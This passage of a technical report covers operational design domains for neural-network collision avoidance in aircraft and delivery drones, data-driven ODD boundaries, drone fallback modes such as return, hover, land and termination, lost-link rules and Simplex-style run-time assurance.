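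The qualifier "include" means that the system works at the stated values in every combination with the other included values. "Exclude" means that the system must not be operated in that condition and must be switched off if the condition arises. Any attribute without a row is assumed to have no effect on the system, and the engineers have to confirm this.

A few rows of the PYCASX table show how far it is from the needs of a small drone.

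| Attribute | PYCASX | Delivery drone below 400 ft |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Include 10,000 to 66,000 ft | The whole flight is below the lower limit |
| Terrain and structures | Exclude any | Flies close to both |
| Adverse weather | Exclude any | Needs separate limits for rain, visibility and light |
| Intruder's equipment | Include ADS-B | May also meet aircraft that broadcast nothing |
| Intruder type | Include aeroplanes | May also meet helicopters, gliders and balloons |
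| Own climb capability | Include 2,000 ft per minute or more | Varies with payload and battery |
| Who flies the manoeuvre | Pilot or remote pilot | The drone's own software |

Adapting the table would take more than changing the numbers. "Exclude any adverse conditions" contains no threshold, so neither a pilot nor a monitor can determine how much drizzle puts the system outside its ODD. This vagueness matters less for PYCASX, which gets positions from satellite navigation and radio broadcasts, than it would for a drone that relies on cameras.

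The exclusions also affect the two aircraft differently. If the weather turns bad during a PYCASX flight, the pilots lose the system's advice but can still look out and steer. A delivery drone that switches off its avoidance software is still flying among other traffic, with nobody on board to take over. Every excluded condition that can arise after take-off therefore needs a fallback mode, but the table has no column for fallback modes.

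The same is true of conditions beyond an included range. PYCASX leaves its ODD on every flight, when the aircraft descends through 10,000 feet to land. Crossing a limit may also be routine for a drone, and its designers can plan for it. For example, if the ODD excludes flight towards a low sun, the drone could cross that limit by turning onto the next leg of its route.

### From the system to the network

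The engineers then divide the system into functions and mark the ones that use machine learning. PYCASX has to locate the aircraft, work out whether a collision is likely and choose an advisory, and announce the advisory to the pilots. Only the choice of advisory uses neural networks. On the MK30, the learned function is detection, so the model ODD would have to describe images.

To write the model ODD, the engineers choose the rows of the system table that affect the learned component and convert them into the quantities that the component receives. VCAS, for example, needs only the difference between the two aircraft's altitudes. The system table allows vertical speeds of up to 5,000 feet per minute, and VCAS looks up to 60 seconds ahead. Two aircraft approaching each other vertically at full speed would together cover 10,000 feet in that time, which matches the table's limit for the difference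 in altitude.

The model ODD has two columns that the system table lacks, one for the source of each value, such as a particular sensor, and one for its statistical distribution. The distribution is included because a network's test results apply in service only if the data in service follow the same distribution as the test data. A training set could include every permitted turn rate and still consist mostly of straight flight, leaving the network with few examples of hard turns.

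Werner and colleagues could fill in the distribution column only for constants, because developers have yet to collect the data for the other entries. Two of the constants are unrealistic. The team set the pilot's reaction time to zero, following earlier research, and assumed that satellite positions contain no error. Taken literally, the zero reaction time puts VCAS outside its model ODD whenever a human pilot flies the advisory. Such an assumption is easy to miss in software, but a regulator can at least challenge it if it is written in a table.

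The finished model ODD for HCAS has 16 attributes. An earlier ODD for the same task, which the MLEAP research consortium wrote for EASA, has six. The earlier ODD omits the type of aircraft, for instance, so a developer could put helicopters in the training data without breaking any limit. Werner and colleagues consider the extra detail an advantage, and in this example it is, but they did not test whether the ten additional attributes lead to a better network or a more reliable monitor. By their own assessment, the method fully met eight of the eleven requirements they had drawn from EASA's guidance and partly met the other three.

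Converting system conditions into model conditions is much harder for a camera. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based landing, warns that system-level limits do not always match the data limits that matter to a network. Two days with the same reported visibility can produce quite different images. The paper also observes that engineers mostly turn to machine learning when they cannot fully specify the operating domain. Writing an ODD then requires the very description they could not provide. VCAS and HCAS largely avoid this problem because they imitate a lookup table that already lists the right answers, but no similar table exists for what an aircraft looks like through a wet lens.

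### Missing rows and bad combinations

An ODD is complete only if it includes every attribute that affects safety. Werner and colleagues suggest using expert reviews, industry standards and additional datasets to look for gaps, but none of these can prove that an ODD is complete.

In 2023, Kaakai and colleagues examined what happens when an ODD is wrong by sorting the data a network might receive by their place in the domain. In their take-off example, the ODD limits altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) but not air temperature. On a day warmer than those in the training data, the network can receive a Mach number within the limits and produce a response suited to a different speed. A monitor that checks only the two limits would not catch this kind of "novelty". Kaakai and colleagues therefore recommend a thorough search for ODD parameters during design. In flight,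 a monitor can still catch some of the resulting errors by checking whether the network's output is within a plausible range.

The same thing could happen to a designer who copied the PYCASX table for a drone with cameras. The table has no row for the position of the sun, and PYCASX does not need one. For the drone, however, leaving out that row would imply that glare has no effect.

Limits can also be too narrow. In the same example, the designers set a maximum of Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed during take-off. A system that enforced this limit strictly would stop using the network during normal operations. Data-handling errors can also let a value pass a range check it should have failed, for example when a scaling mistake turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000. Comparing the value with a reading from an independent sensor could reveal the mistake.

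Setting limits for each parameter separately can also allow combinations that cannot occur. Kaakai and colleagues point out that an altitude of 15,000 feet and a speed of zero are each within the take-off limits but cannot occur together, because no airport has a runway that high. The PYCASX table has a similar problem. It includes airspeeds from 0 to 600 knots and altitudes up to 66,000 feet, so an aeroplane with zero airspeed at 66,000 feet is formally inside the ODD.

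Impossible combinations mainly waste testing effort. Unsafe combinations that can occur are much more serious, because "include" means that the system can handle them. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their format cannot express a condition that links several attributes or depends on time. They suggest using a formal modelling language and translating the result into logic, so that software can check an ODD for contradictions. Engineers would still have to discover a linked condition before they could state it in this language.

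### Drawing the boundary from recorded data

Christensen and colleagues try to discover linked conditions from data. Their method treats each recorded state as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. A VCAS state, for example, consists of the relative altitude, the aircraft's own vertical speed, the time to closest approach and the previous advisory. (The intruder's vertical speed was zero throughout the data, so the team left it out.) A new state **x** has an affinity with recorded point *i* of

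αᵢ(**x**) = exp(−½ · Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / wᵢₖ²)

where *k* runs over the attributes and wᵢₖ is the width of the point's influence along attribute *k*. The affinity is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. The method sets the widths from the spacing of the data. Where points are close together, their influence is wide enough to bridge the gaps between them, while an isolated point affects only a small area. The affinities then combine into one score:

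α(**x**) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(**x**))

A state with an affinity of 0.6 to each of two recorded points, and zero to all others, scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The state counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold ζ.

To set the threshold, the engineers choose a false-exclusion budget, the largest share of valid states they are willing to reject. They leave some records out when building the ODD and score them afterwards. With 999 held-back records and a budget of 10%, the threshold is the hundredth-lowest score. A future state then has at most a 10% chance of scoring below the threshold, provided it comes from the same kind of operation as the records.

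The budget does not limit the opposite error, which is accepting a state that should be excluded. To limit that error, engineers can supply examples of such states. The algorithm then narrows the influence of nearby recorded points until every example scores below a chosen maximum.

Christensen and colleagues built data-driven ODDs for VCAS and HCAS and compared them with the known ODDs, which are simple ranges for each attribute. They used a million test states for each system. They drew half evenly from the known ranges widened by 10% and made the other half by adding random changes to recorded states. Precision is the share of accepted states that were inside the known ODD, and recall is the share of states inside the known ODD that the method accepted.

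| | VCAS | HCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded states | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Share of test states inside the known ODD | 0.789 | 0.738 |
| Threshold for a 10% false-exclusion budget | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Precision at that threshold | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| Recall at that threshold | 0.592 | 0.461 |
| Recall at the lowest threshold tested | 0.633 | 0.655 |

The method rarely accepted a state it should have rejected. The HCAS figures imply that it accepted at most about 1.3% of the test states outside the known ODD. But it rejected 41% of the valid VCAS states and 54% of the valid HCAS states.

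Suppose an aircraft used this ODD as its run-time monitor and switched to a fallback mode at every rejection. If it met states in the same proportions as the test, it would lose its learned vertical avoidance in two-fifths of valid states and its learned turns in more than half. Real encounters would not be spread out like the test states. If they resembled the recorded data, the budget would limit rejections to 10%. That is still a lot for a monitor that checks once a second, because at the full 10% it would reject an average of four readings in a 40-second encounter, and a single rejection could trigger a switch.

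Some of those switches might be justified. The known ODD defines the values the designers allowed, which may include states where the networks choose poor advisories, and the team did not check the advisories in the rejected states. The recall figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how many switches would be unnecessary. Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. Even at the lowest threshold tested, the method rejected more than a third of the valid states because the recorded data did not cover large parts of the permitted ranges. A manufacturer would need to collect data there or accept a smaller ODD.

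In the known ODDs, the limit on one variable never depends on the value of another, so the team ran a separate test with a condition that combines two variables. They excluded VCAS states in which the aircraft were within 300 feet vertically and within eight seconds of closest approach. A state with 200 feet of vertical separation is acceptable 30 seconds before closest approach, and a state with 2,000 feet is acceptable five seconds before, but 200 feet at five seconds is not.

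One simple way to draw an ODD around data is a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every point. The hull wrongly accepted more than half of the held-out states from the excluded region (a false-positive rate of 0.547). The new method's rate was 0.042, or 0.0055 when the team supplied examples from the region. The method can therefore represent a linked condition that a table of separate ranges cannot. But it guarantees exclusion only at the examples supplied, so the ODD may still include an unsafe combination that nobody has thought of.

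Excluding this region is useful for testing the geometry but would be a strange choice in service, because the region covers the last seconds before a possible collision. An aircraft that stopped using VCAS there would need a fallback mode that could take over and work in under eight seconds.

The method has some practical weaknesses. It treats bearings of +179 and −179 degrees as far apart, although they differ by only two degrees. The calibration step is essential, because with a fixed threshold of 0.5 the method accepted 86% of the states outside the true domain in an artificial test with five attributes. The method also stores hundreds of thousands of points, which seems odd for networks meant to save memory. This may be easy to fix, since the VCAS results at the lowest threshold barely changed with only 5,000 recorded states.

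The main limitation, which Christensen and colleagues state, is that the resulting ODD reflects where recorded data are dense, not which conditions are safe. It therefore includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records and leaves out safe ones that do not. They did not test what happens when conditions in service differ from those in the records, or when someone has labelled the records wrongly. They recommend the method as a supplement to expert work.

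For delivery drones this limitation could be severe, because most flights never meet another aircraft. A fleet might fly towards the low sun thousands of times without incident. A data-driven ODD built from its flight logs would then include low sun, even though the detector had never had to find an aircraft in those conditions. The logs would need to come from encounters where the team knew the other aircraft's position and could tell whether the drone had detected it.

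### An ODD table for the delivery drone

Engineers could combine the two approaches by writing a table of measurable limits and then using encounter data to look for gaps and bad combinations. The table below lists such limits for a delivery drone with cameras. The values are invented for illustration and do not describe the MK30 or any other product.

| Attribute | Qualifier | Value | Related quantity in the images | How to check it |
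|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Include | 5 km or more | Contrast between aircraft and background | Weather report before launch; image contrast in flight |
| Daylight | Include | 1,000 lux or more | Exposure time and noise | Light sensor |
| Sun near a camera's line of sight | Exclude | Within 20° | Share of overexposed pixels | Calculation from time, position and heading |
| Rain rate | Include | 0 to 2 mm per hour | Streaks and blur | Rain sensor or weather radar |
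| Background | Include | Sky, fields or woodland | Number of edges around the aircraft | Map of the route |
| Intruder type | Include | Light aeroplanes, helicopters, gliders and balloons | Width of the aircraft in pixels | Traffic survey before approval |
| Closing speed | Include | Up to 70 m/s | Number of frames before closest approach | Traffic survey before approval |
| Own climb rate | Include | 5 m/s or more | None, because only the decision rules use it | Payload and battery state |

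The fourth column is the start of a model ODD. For example, a camera with 20 pixels per degree would show an aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan 800 metres away as about 16 pixels wide. If the training images contained only larger aircraft, the drone could meet every limit in the third column while its network worked outside the model ODD.

The drone cannot check all of these limits itself. It can measure light and calculate the sun's angle, but it can determine an intruder's type and speed only after detecting it. The manufacturer therefore has to assume the most demanding traffic the drone is likely to meet, and the approval has to restrict flights to places where that assumption holds.

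The table also permits a dangerous combination. The drone has to detect an intruder early enough to track it and then move out of the way, which requires

R ≥ v · (t + d / c)

where R is the detection range, v the closing speed, t the time needed to track the intruder and decide, d the distance the drone has to climb and c its climb rate. With three seconds for tracking and a 30-metre climb at 5 metres per second, the drone needs nine seconds, ignoring the time it takes to reach its full climb rate. Suppose that tests put the detection range at 800 metres in 10-kilometre visibility and 500 metres in 5-kilometre visibility.

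| Visibility | Detection range | Time available at 50 m/s | Time available at 70 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 800 m | 16 s | 11.4 s |
| 5 km | 500 m | 10 s | 7.1 s |

The drone has enough time to avoid a slow intruder in the lowest permitted visibility, or the fastest permitted intruder in clear air. When both limits occur together, it is almost two seconds short. A manufacturer that tested each limit separately, with everything else favourable, would miss this problem.

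Raising the minimum visibility would make the table consistent. At a closing speed of 70 metres per second, the drone needs a detection range of 630 metres, which corresponds to a visibility of a little over 7 kilometres if the range increases steadily between the two tested values. The drone would then have to stay on the ground on hazy days, even in places where all the traffic is slow. Lowering the limit on closing speed to 55 metres per second would also make the table consistent, but the drone cannot make other aircraft fly more slowly.

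A condition that links visibility to speed could avoid some of that loss. If the drone's own speed accounts for 20 of the 70 metres per second in a head-on encounter, slowing to 5 metres per second reduces the closing speed to 55 and increases the time available to 9.1 seconds. The ODD could then allow slow flight in visibility between 5 and 7 kilometres. A table of separate ranges cannot express this rule, so the rule would need an additional column or a formal language.

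The limit on climb rate also interacts with the others. If a cold battery cut the climb rate to 3 metres per second, the climb would take 13 seconds, which is too long to avoid the fastest intruders even in clear air. The minimum of 5 metres per second prevents this only if the drone checks its available climb rate during the flight as well as before launch.

Rain can also affect the camera after it stops. After a shower on the winter afternoon, the rain rate is zero, but water remains on the lens. If the sun is 25 degrees from the camera's line of sight, the drone is also within the glare limit, yet the droplets may scatter sunlight across the image and hide an approaching aircraft. The table needs a row for water on the lens, with a value that the drone can measure from blur in its images. The manufacturer would also have to test a wet lens and a low sun together, since testing either condition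 alone would miss this effect.

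## What the aircraft does when avoidance is no longer trusted

A delivery drone that turns towards a low sun with water on its lens may leave its operational design domain (ODD) in mid-air, with other aircraft still around it. Its designers therefore have to choose a fallback mode in advance. The drone could return home, hover, land, divert to a prepared site, switch to simpler avoidance rules, hand control to a person or terminate the flight. Each option depends on some equipment still working, and most leave the drone in the air for a while without avoidance that can be trusted.

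Drone manuals, autopilot documentation and the international rules for lost link (the loss of the radio connection between an aircraft and its remote pilot) describe fallback behaviour in detail. They are good evidence of what designers intend, but they give no success rates, and most deal with faults other than unreliable collision avoidance. PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source autopilots, have failsafes (automatic responses to a fault) for a low battery, a lost radio signal or a lost position. None of these would trigger if the camera still delivered pictures but the neural network no longer detected other aircraft in them.

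### Returning home

DJI's (2025) manual for the Matrice 400, a professional multirotor, describes a typical return. In good light, the drone plans a path around obstacles. In poor light, it climbs to a preset height, 100 metres by default, and flies home in a straight line. Either way, it must have recorded its home position at take-off, be able to determine its current position and have enough battery to fly home against the wind.

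Returning home stops a drone with a failing radio or battery from straying further from its operator. It does not help the drone avoid other traffic, and the climb during the return can bring a drone that was cruising at 60 metres closer to crewed aircraft.

DJI warns that the drone cannot sense obstacles on its return flight if conditions do not suit its sensors. The cameras do not work properly near surfaces darker than 0.5 lux or brighter than 40,000 lux. DJI advises extra caution below 300 lux or above 10,000 lux when using the function that steers around obstacles. The drone's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects obstacles less well when the drone flies towards the sun or when there are water droplets on the sensor. DJI tells pilots not to fly in rain.

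These limits resemble the model operational design domain (ODD) of a camera system, but they apply to obstacles such as trees and buildings. DJI also states that the aircraft cannot actively avoid fast-moving objects. The aircraft's ADS-B receiver only displays warnings to the pilot.

Returning home can be a poor response to rain. Suppose rain across the whole area rises above the limit in a drone's ODD when the drone is 6 kilometres from home. Flying back at 15 metres per second would take 400 seconds and descending from 60 metres at 2 metres per second another 30, so the drone would spend 430 seconds outside its ODD. Flying to a prepared site 900 metres away and landing there would take 90 seconds, and landing on the spot would take 30. If other aircraft appear at a steady rate, the return would expose the drone to almost five times as many as the diversion and 14 times as many as the immediate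 landing. A headwind of 5 metres per second would lengthen the flight home to ten minutes.

Glare is different because turning round may put the sun behind the camera and bring the drone back inside its ODD within seconds. This helps only if the route home leads away from the sun and no other camera on the drone then faces it. The FAA's questionnaire *Detect and Avoid Equipment and Systems* (2025) includes a question on which way obstacle sensors point. A designer needs the same information to decide whether a turn is a useful fallback.

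Some drones retrace their route, since they have already flown it without hitting anything. When the Matrice 400 loses its signal in poor light, it hovers and then retraces its route. The manual is inconsistent about when the drone then switches to the straight-line return, so an inspector could not tell which path to expect. According to the text, it switches after 50 metres, but according to the summary table, it switches when the signal is restored.

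### Hovering and waiting

A multirotor can brake and hover if it has a position estimate and enough power. Hovering keeps the drone from flying further into bad conditions and gives a person time to respond. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the default for most faults is to hold position for a set time before doing anything else. Hovering also works well for avoiding fixed obstacles such as buildings.

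Other aircraft keep moving. Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres per second can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It stops in four seconds, over a distance of v²/2a, or 40 metres. A light aircraft is 800 metres away, flying at 50 metres per second.

- If the two are head-on, they would meet in 11.4 seconds. When the drone brakes, the aircraft reaches it after 15.2 seconds instead. The drone has gained less than four seconds and is still directly in the aircraft's path.
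- If their paths cross at right angles and both would reach the crossing point in 16 seconds, braking works. The drone stops 280 metres short of the aircraft's path.
- If the drone is 40 metres short of the aircraft's path when it brakes, it stops exactly on it. Had it flown on, it would have been 280 metres past the path by the time the aircraft arrived.

Hovering can remove a conflict with another aircraft, leave it in place or create one, depending on where the drone stops. The drone needs to know the other aircraft's path to tell which will happen, and with a blinded camera it may not. Hovering is also a poor choice when the battery is low or when the condition that triggered the hover will outlast the battery, as a low sun usually will.

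Fixed-wing drones cannot hover because their wings produce lift only while air flows over them. Below a minimum speed, the lift no longer supports the aircraft's weight. "Hold" for these drones means flying in a circle with radius

r = v² / (g · tan φ)

where v is the airspeed, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the bank angle. At 25 metres per second and 30 degrees of bank, the radius is 110 metres and each lap takes about 28 seconds. A forward camera that is unreliable within 20 degrees of a low sun would be dazzled for about three seconds of every lap, and the drone would be looking away from any given intruder for much longer.

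If a fixed-wing drone has also lost its position estimate, PX4 makes it circle at a constant bank angle and then descend. The drone cannot correct for wind without that estimate, so a wind of 8 metres per second would carry the circle 480 metres in a minute. Hybrid drones that take off vertically can switch to hovering, but their range in that mode is much shorter.

### Landing at once or at a prepared site

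Landing on the spot removes the drone from traffic soonest and needs the least equipment. When the PX4 autopilot's position estimate becomes unreliable during an automatic flight, the drone first tries to return home, which requires a valid global position. If it can't, it lands using a local estimate of its own movement. Without any estimate, a multirotor descends and drifts with the wind.

Landing an aircraft that can no longer be trusted to avoid collisions moves the danger from the air to the ground. *Operation of Aircraft* (2025), a Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji standard for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft, requires pilots to put the safety of people on the ground before recovery of the aircraft. It also requires them to reconsider their emergency landing areas during the flight, taking account of terrain, population density and gatherings in the open. A delivery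 drone over a busy road should not land immediately just because its camera is wet.

The Matrice 400 checks the ground with its downward sensors before it lands. If the ground looks unsuitable, it hovers and waits for the pilot to confirm, which the pilot can do only while there is a link. DJI also warns that the downward cameras may not work properly over water, so the drone may land in it.

Prepared landing sites reduce the risk on the ground. ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* includes an option to jump to the nearest landing sequence in the flight plan, or to return home if the plan has none. PX4 can choose between home and the closest eligible "rally point", an alternative landing place. The drone needs a position estimate and enough battery to reach the site, and the operator needs to know that the site is clear. On a single route, sites 1.8 kilometres apart would keep the drone within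 900 metres of one, as in the rain example.

A badly chosen landing site can cause a new fault. PX4 can add an inner boundary to its geofence, the virtual fence around the permitted area, so that the drone reacts before it crosses the outer one. However, PX4 does not check whether rally points, the preset landing sites, lie within the inner boundary. A drone diverting to a rally point between the two boundaries would therefore trigger the inner boundary's response on the way, and if that response is to hold position, the drone could stop short of the landing site.

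### Switching to simpler avoidance rules

Conventional rules can replace a learned component, but designers first need to know which component has failed. If the learned decision logic is unreliable, simpler rules can use the same tracks of other aircraft. One version, which has formal proofs, uses an exact lookup table to take over individual decisions. If the camera is blinded, changing the rules will not help because there are no tracks of aircraft that do not broadcast.

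PX4's *Detect and Avoid* documents a rule-based system for cooperative traffic. Its simpler mode raises an alert if the drone is near the other aircraft's projected track, the vertical separation is small and the time to collision is short. It calculates that time cautiously, dividing the distance between the aircraft by the sum of their speeds as if they were flying straight at each other. A second mode has four alert levels, based on the "well clear" and near mid-air collision distances and on versions of both that grow with speed.

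By default, the system only warns the operator. The operator can set it to hold, return, land or terminate the flight, but it does not plan a path around the other aircraft. "Return" could therefore send the drone towards an intruder coming from the direction of home. The rules that Callari and colleagues tested for the MK30 choose a direction from the geometry of the encounter, so they are a better model for a fallback that has to avoid traffic.

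Broadcast-based rules need a working receiver, current position data and altitudes measured in the same way. PX4 compares the two aircraft's altitudes without checking whether one comes from air pressure and the other from satellite navigation. The error from such a mismatch could matter because the vertical limit for a near mid-air collision is only 100 feet. With good data, these rules are a reasonable fallback where all traffic broadcasts, but they could give the operator false confidence near a gliding club, where some aircraft may not broadcast.

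### Handing over to a person

The drone hands over control by alerting a remote pilot, holding or continuing on a safe path, and waiting for commands. During PX4's initial hold, the pilot can override the failsafe by selecting another flight mode, but not by moving the control sticks. Similarly, when poor light disables part of the Matrice 400's sensing, the drone brakes for obstacles instead of steering around them, and the pilot must centre the stick before flying on.

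A remote pilot can use information the drone lacks, such as a radio call from the other aircraft or a weather report. This requires that the link work in both directions, that the pilot be free, and that at least some of the information come from a source other than the failed sensor, since a pilot watching video from a dazzled camera sees the same glare.

The Fijian standard covers the transfer of an aircraft from one control station to another. The first pilot stays responsible until the second confirms control, and only one station may control the aircraft at a time. Before the transfer, the second pilot must receive the aircraft's location, the surrounding traffic, the weather and the state of the link. These rules are sensible for a planned transfer, but the briefing could easily take longer than a delivery drone's 20-second encounter. Experiments with pilots can measure how long a takeover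 takes. Handover suits slow problems, such as worsening visibility with no traffic nearby. It is the wrong choice when the link is down, when a collision is seconds away or when one person supervises many drones.

### Ending the flight

Flight termination is the most drastic fallback and needs the least to work. According to PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration*, the autopilot turns off all its controllers and sets its outputs to preset values, which can release a parachute. PX4 disables termination by default. ArduPilot's version stops the motors, and its developers call it a dangerous option that operators should not use in most cases.

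Termination prevents an out-of-control drone from flying into busy airspace or over a crowd, but the drone then falls. From 60 metres, ignoring air resistance, it hits the ground after 3.5 seconds at more than 120 kilometres per hour. A parachute that slows the descent to 5 metres per second makes the impact much gentler, but the drone then takes 12 seconds to land and drifts almost 100 metres in a wind of 8 metres per second.

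A drone whose only fault is poor detection can still fly and land normally. Terminating its flight would replace a small chance of meeting another aircraft with a near-certain crash, so termination should happen only after milder fallbacks have failed and the drone has reached the outer edge of its permitted area.

### When the link is lost

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, has written the most detailed rules for any of these faults. They cover international flights under instrument flight rules, not parcel deliveries below 400 feet, but they show how a regulator can define a fallback. *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025), a consultation draft from the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji, reproduces ICAO's text on the link. ICAO set that text to apply from 26 November 2026.

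The rules describe three link states. In the nominal state, the pilot can manage the flight safely. When the link becomes inadequate, the aircraft enters a decision state. If the link does not recover within a time that depends on the airspace, the aircraft enters the lost-link state. Only the pilot can then return it to the nominal state, so an intermittent connection cannot keep switching the aircraft between two behaviours. Each station must log every decision state and lost link, with the aircraft's location, the time and, where practicable, the probable cause.

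The Fijian operating standard requires an aircraft that has lost its control link to be able to follow a pre-programmed, predictable flight profile. According to CFI Notebook's training page *Lost Link*, the operator should plan a route, places to circle, altitudes, communications and points at which to end the flight if recovery is not feasible. Where aircraft must carry transponders, the drone also transmits code 7400 to tell controllers that the link is lost. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) reserved the code for this use in the United States. The United Kingdom has since adopted it, though Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400* reported that ICAO had not yet officially recognised it.

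A drone can keep avoiding other aircraft after it loses its control link. *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (Diotalevi, 2026), written for the international federation of air traffic controllers, describes amendments warning intercepting crews that a drone's detect-and-avoid system stays active during a lost link. The drone may therefore react automatically to any aircraft that comes close, including one without an active transponder. This is safer than following the planned route into another aircraft, but it makes the drone's path less predictable.

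Losing the link is more serious if the drone depends on the ground for avoidance, because its radar is there or because a pilot has to approve each manoeuvre. The drone then loses avoidance too. ICAO's rules reduce this risk by giving urgent detect-and-avoid messages the second-highest priority on the link, after flight-control messages. Diotalevi reports that the connection between the two systems still needs work. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission has recommended postponing the international operating standards for these aircraft until November 2030.

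A drone can also lose its link while its camera is dazzled. Transponder code 7400 would alert a controller to the lost link but not to the dazzled camera, so the controller might expect the drone to avoid a nearby glider it could not detect. A small drone far from controlled airspace may have neither a transponder nor a controller to warn, so its lost-link route has to be acceptable even without working avoidance.

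### When many drones fall back together

The PX4 and Matrice 400 documentation mostly describes how a single aircraft responds, but in a fleet, one cause can affect many drones at once. A shower can cover a whole service area, a network outage can cut every link, and a low sun can dazzle every drone flying toward it. Drones that run the same neural network are also likely to fail in the same conditions.

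Suppose 20 drones respond to a rain shower by flying straight back to one hub, at the same height and from evenly spaced directions. At 100 metres from the hub, neighbouring paths are 31 metres apart. Avoidance tubes with a 30-metre radius, like the MK30's, would start to overlap about 190 metres from the hub.

The drones may also have to queue to land. If the 20 drones arrive over 400 seconds and the hub can land one per minute, 13 or 14 are still in the air when the last one arrives, and that drone waits more than 12 minutes. PX4 can calculate when a drone must turn back to reach home with enough battery, including the descent and a safety margin, but the calculation does not include time spent queuing. Returning home is normally a sensible fallback, but when all the drones do it at once, some might run low on battery while they wait and have to make emergency landings.

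An operator can reduce the problem by assigning each drone a different return height, landing site or delay. It must assign these before the flight, because the fault that sends the drones home may also prevent the operations centre from reaching them. Landing at scattered sites avoids crowding at the hub, but the operator has to prepare and check more sites.

### Which fallback comes first

The table below matches causes to fallbacks for a small multirotor with cameras and an ADS-B receiver. The pairings are based on the reasoning above, not on flight tests.

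| Cause | Suitable fallback | What must still work | Poor choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded camera, no known traffic | Turn away if that ends the problem; otherwise land at the nearest prepared site | Position, battery, list of sites | Long flight home through the same conditions |
| Blinded camera, intruder broadcasting | Rule-based manoeuvre using the broadcast, then a prepared site | Receiver, position | Hovering without checking the intruder's path |
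| Lost link, avoidance working | Pre-programmed route with avoidance active | Position, battery, sensors | Waiting for a pilot |
| Lost link and blinded camera | Nearest prepared site by a pre-planned route | Position, battery | Handing over to a person |
| Low battery | Nearest site within reach; land at once if there is none | Battery estimate, position | Hovering |
| Intruder present, avoidance working | Normal avoiding manoeuvre before any other fallback | Sensors, room to manoeuvre | Returning home towards the intruder |
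| Lost position | Controlled descent, or a parachute if fitted | Attitude control | Returning home |
| Out of control near the edge of the permitted area | Termination | Termination system | Any fallback that needs steering |

Several faults can occur together, so the drone also needs an order of priority for its responses. PX4 ranks them by severity, from a warning through hold, return and land to termination, and carries out the most severe one that any current fault triggers. If one fault triggers a return and another triggers a landing, the drone lands.

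This rule is clear and easy to test, but it ranks responses by severity, not by how soon each danger will arrive. Suppose an operator has set PX4 to hold when it receives a report of conflicting traffic, and the drone is already returning home because of high wind. Return outranks hold, so the drone warns the operator but keeps flying home. If it is already landing, only termination can interrupt it. An operator who read only the traffic settings would expect the drone to stop in both cases.

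A better order of failsafes would depend on the time left. If another aircraft will arrive in 16 seconds and the drone's battery will last four minutes, the drone should first move out of the aircraft's path and then divert to land. If the battery will last only 20 seconds, the drone has to start landing immediately and avoid the aircraft as well as it can on the way down. The manufacturer should declare this order because inspectors cannot work it out from a list of separate failsafes. With four causes (a blinded sensor, a lost link, a low battery and an intruder), there are only 11 combinations of two or more, so an inspector could check all of them.

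The declaration also has to include the operator's settings. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* allows a copter that loses its signal to do nothing, land, return home or retrace its path, so two identical drones could behave differently. Some protections do not work until someone configures them. For example, the PX4 failsafe that calculates when to turn back needs an estimate of the remaining flight time. Until the operator enters the battery's capacity, PX4 has no estimate for batteries it measures itself, and the failsafe neither triggers nor gives a warning.

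PX4's developers also provide simulated traffic for testing the order of responses. In one documented run, they set the four alert levels to hold, return, land and terminate, and fed the autopilot reports of an aircraft coming steadily closer. The drone held when the aircraft was 2,366 metres away, began to return at 1,773, began to land at 527 and terminated its flight at 124. But the test software places the simulated aircraft relative to the drone's current position, so the aircraft comes closer wherever the drone goes. The run therefore shows that the autopilot carries out its settings, but not whether holding, returning or landing would have prevented a collision.

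## Switching rules that can be specified and audited

PX4's settings determine what a drone does once it has recognised a problem. The drone's designers also need a rule for recognising the problem in time, written so that an inspector can check whether the drone followed it. Control theory gives conditions under which a switch is safe. Run-time verification, which checks a system against a formal specification while it operates, provides ways to write and test the rule. Designers can use methods from both fields to prove that software will switch when its inputs meet a stated condition, but not that a camera's estimate of visibility is right or that the threshold is well chosen.

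### A backup that can still reach safety

In run-time assurance, a trusted system overrides one that nobody can fully verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces the idea with an incident from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

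A common version is the Simplex architecture. A primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, normally flies the aircraft. If a monitor detects that the aircraft is approaching an unsafe state, a switch gives control to a simpler, verified backup. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper and quote a 2001 description of the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity".

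The backup can perform worse than the primary controller, but it must be able to reach safety from the state in which it takes over. Hobbs and colleagues express this condition as a set of states:

S = { x : φ(t; x) ∈ A for all t from 0 to T, and φ(T; x) ∈ B }

Here x is the current state, φ(t; x) the state after t seconds of flying the backup, A the set of allowed states, and B a set of states in which the aircraft can stay safe indefinitely. The monitor has to trigger the switch while x is still in S. For example, suppose a drone flying at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to brake. At 35 metres from a building, it is still in A because it has not hit anything, but it has already left S. If the monitor and switch take two seconds, the process has to start when the drone is at least 80 metres away.

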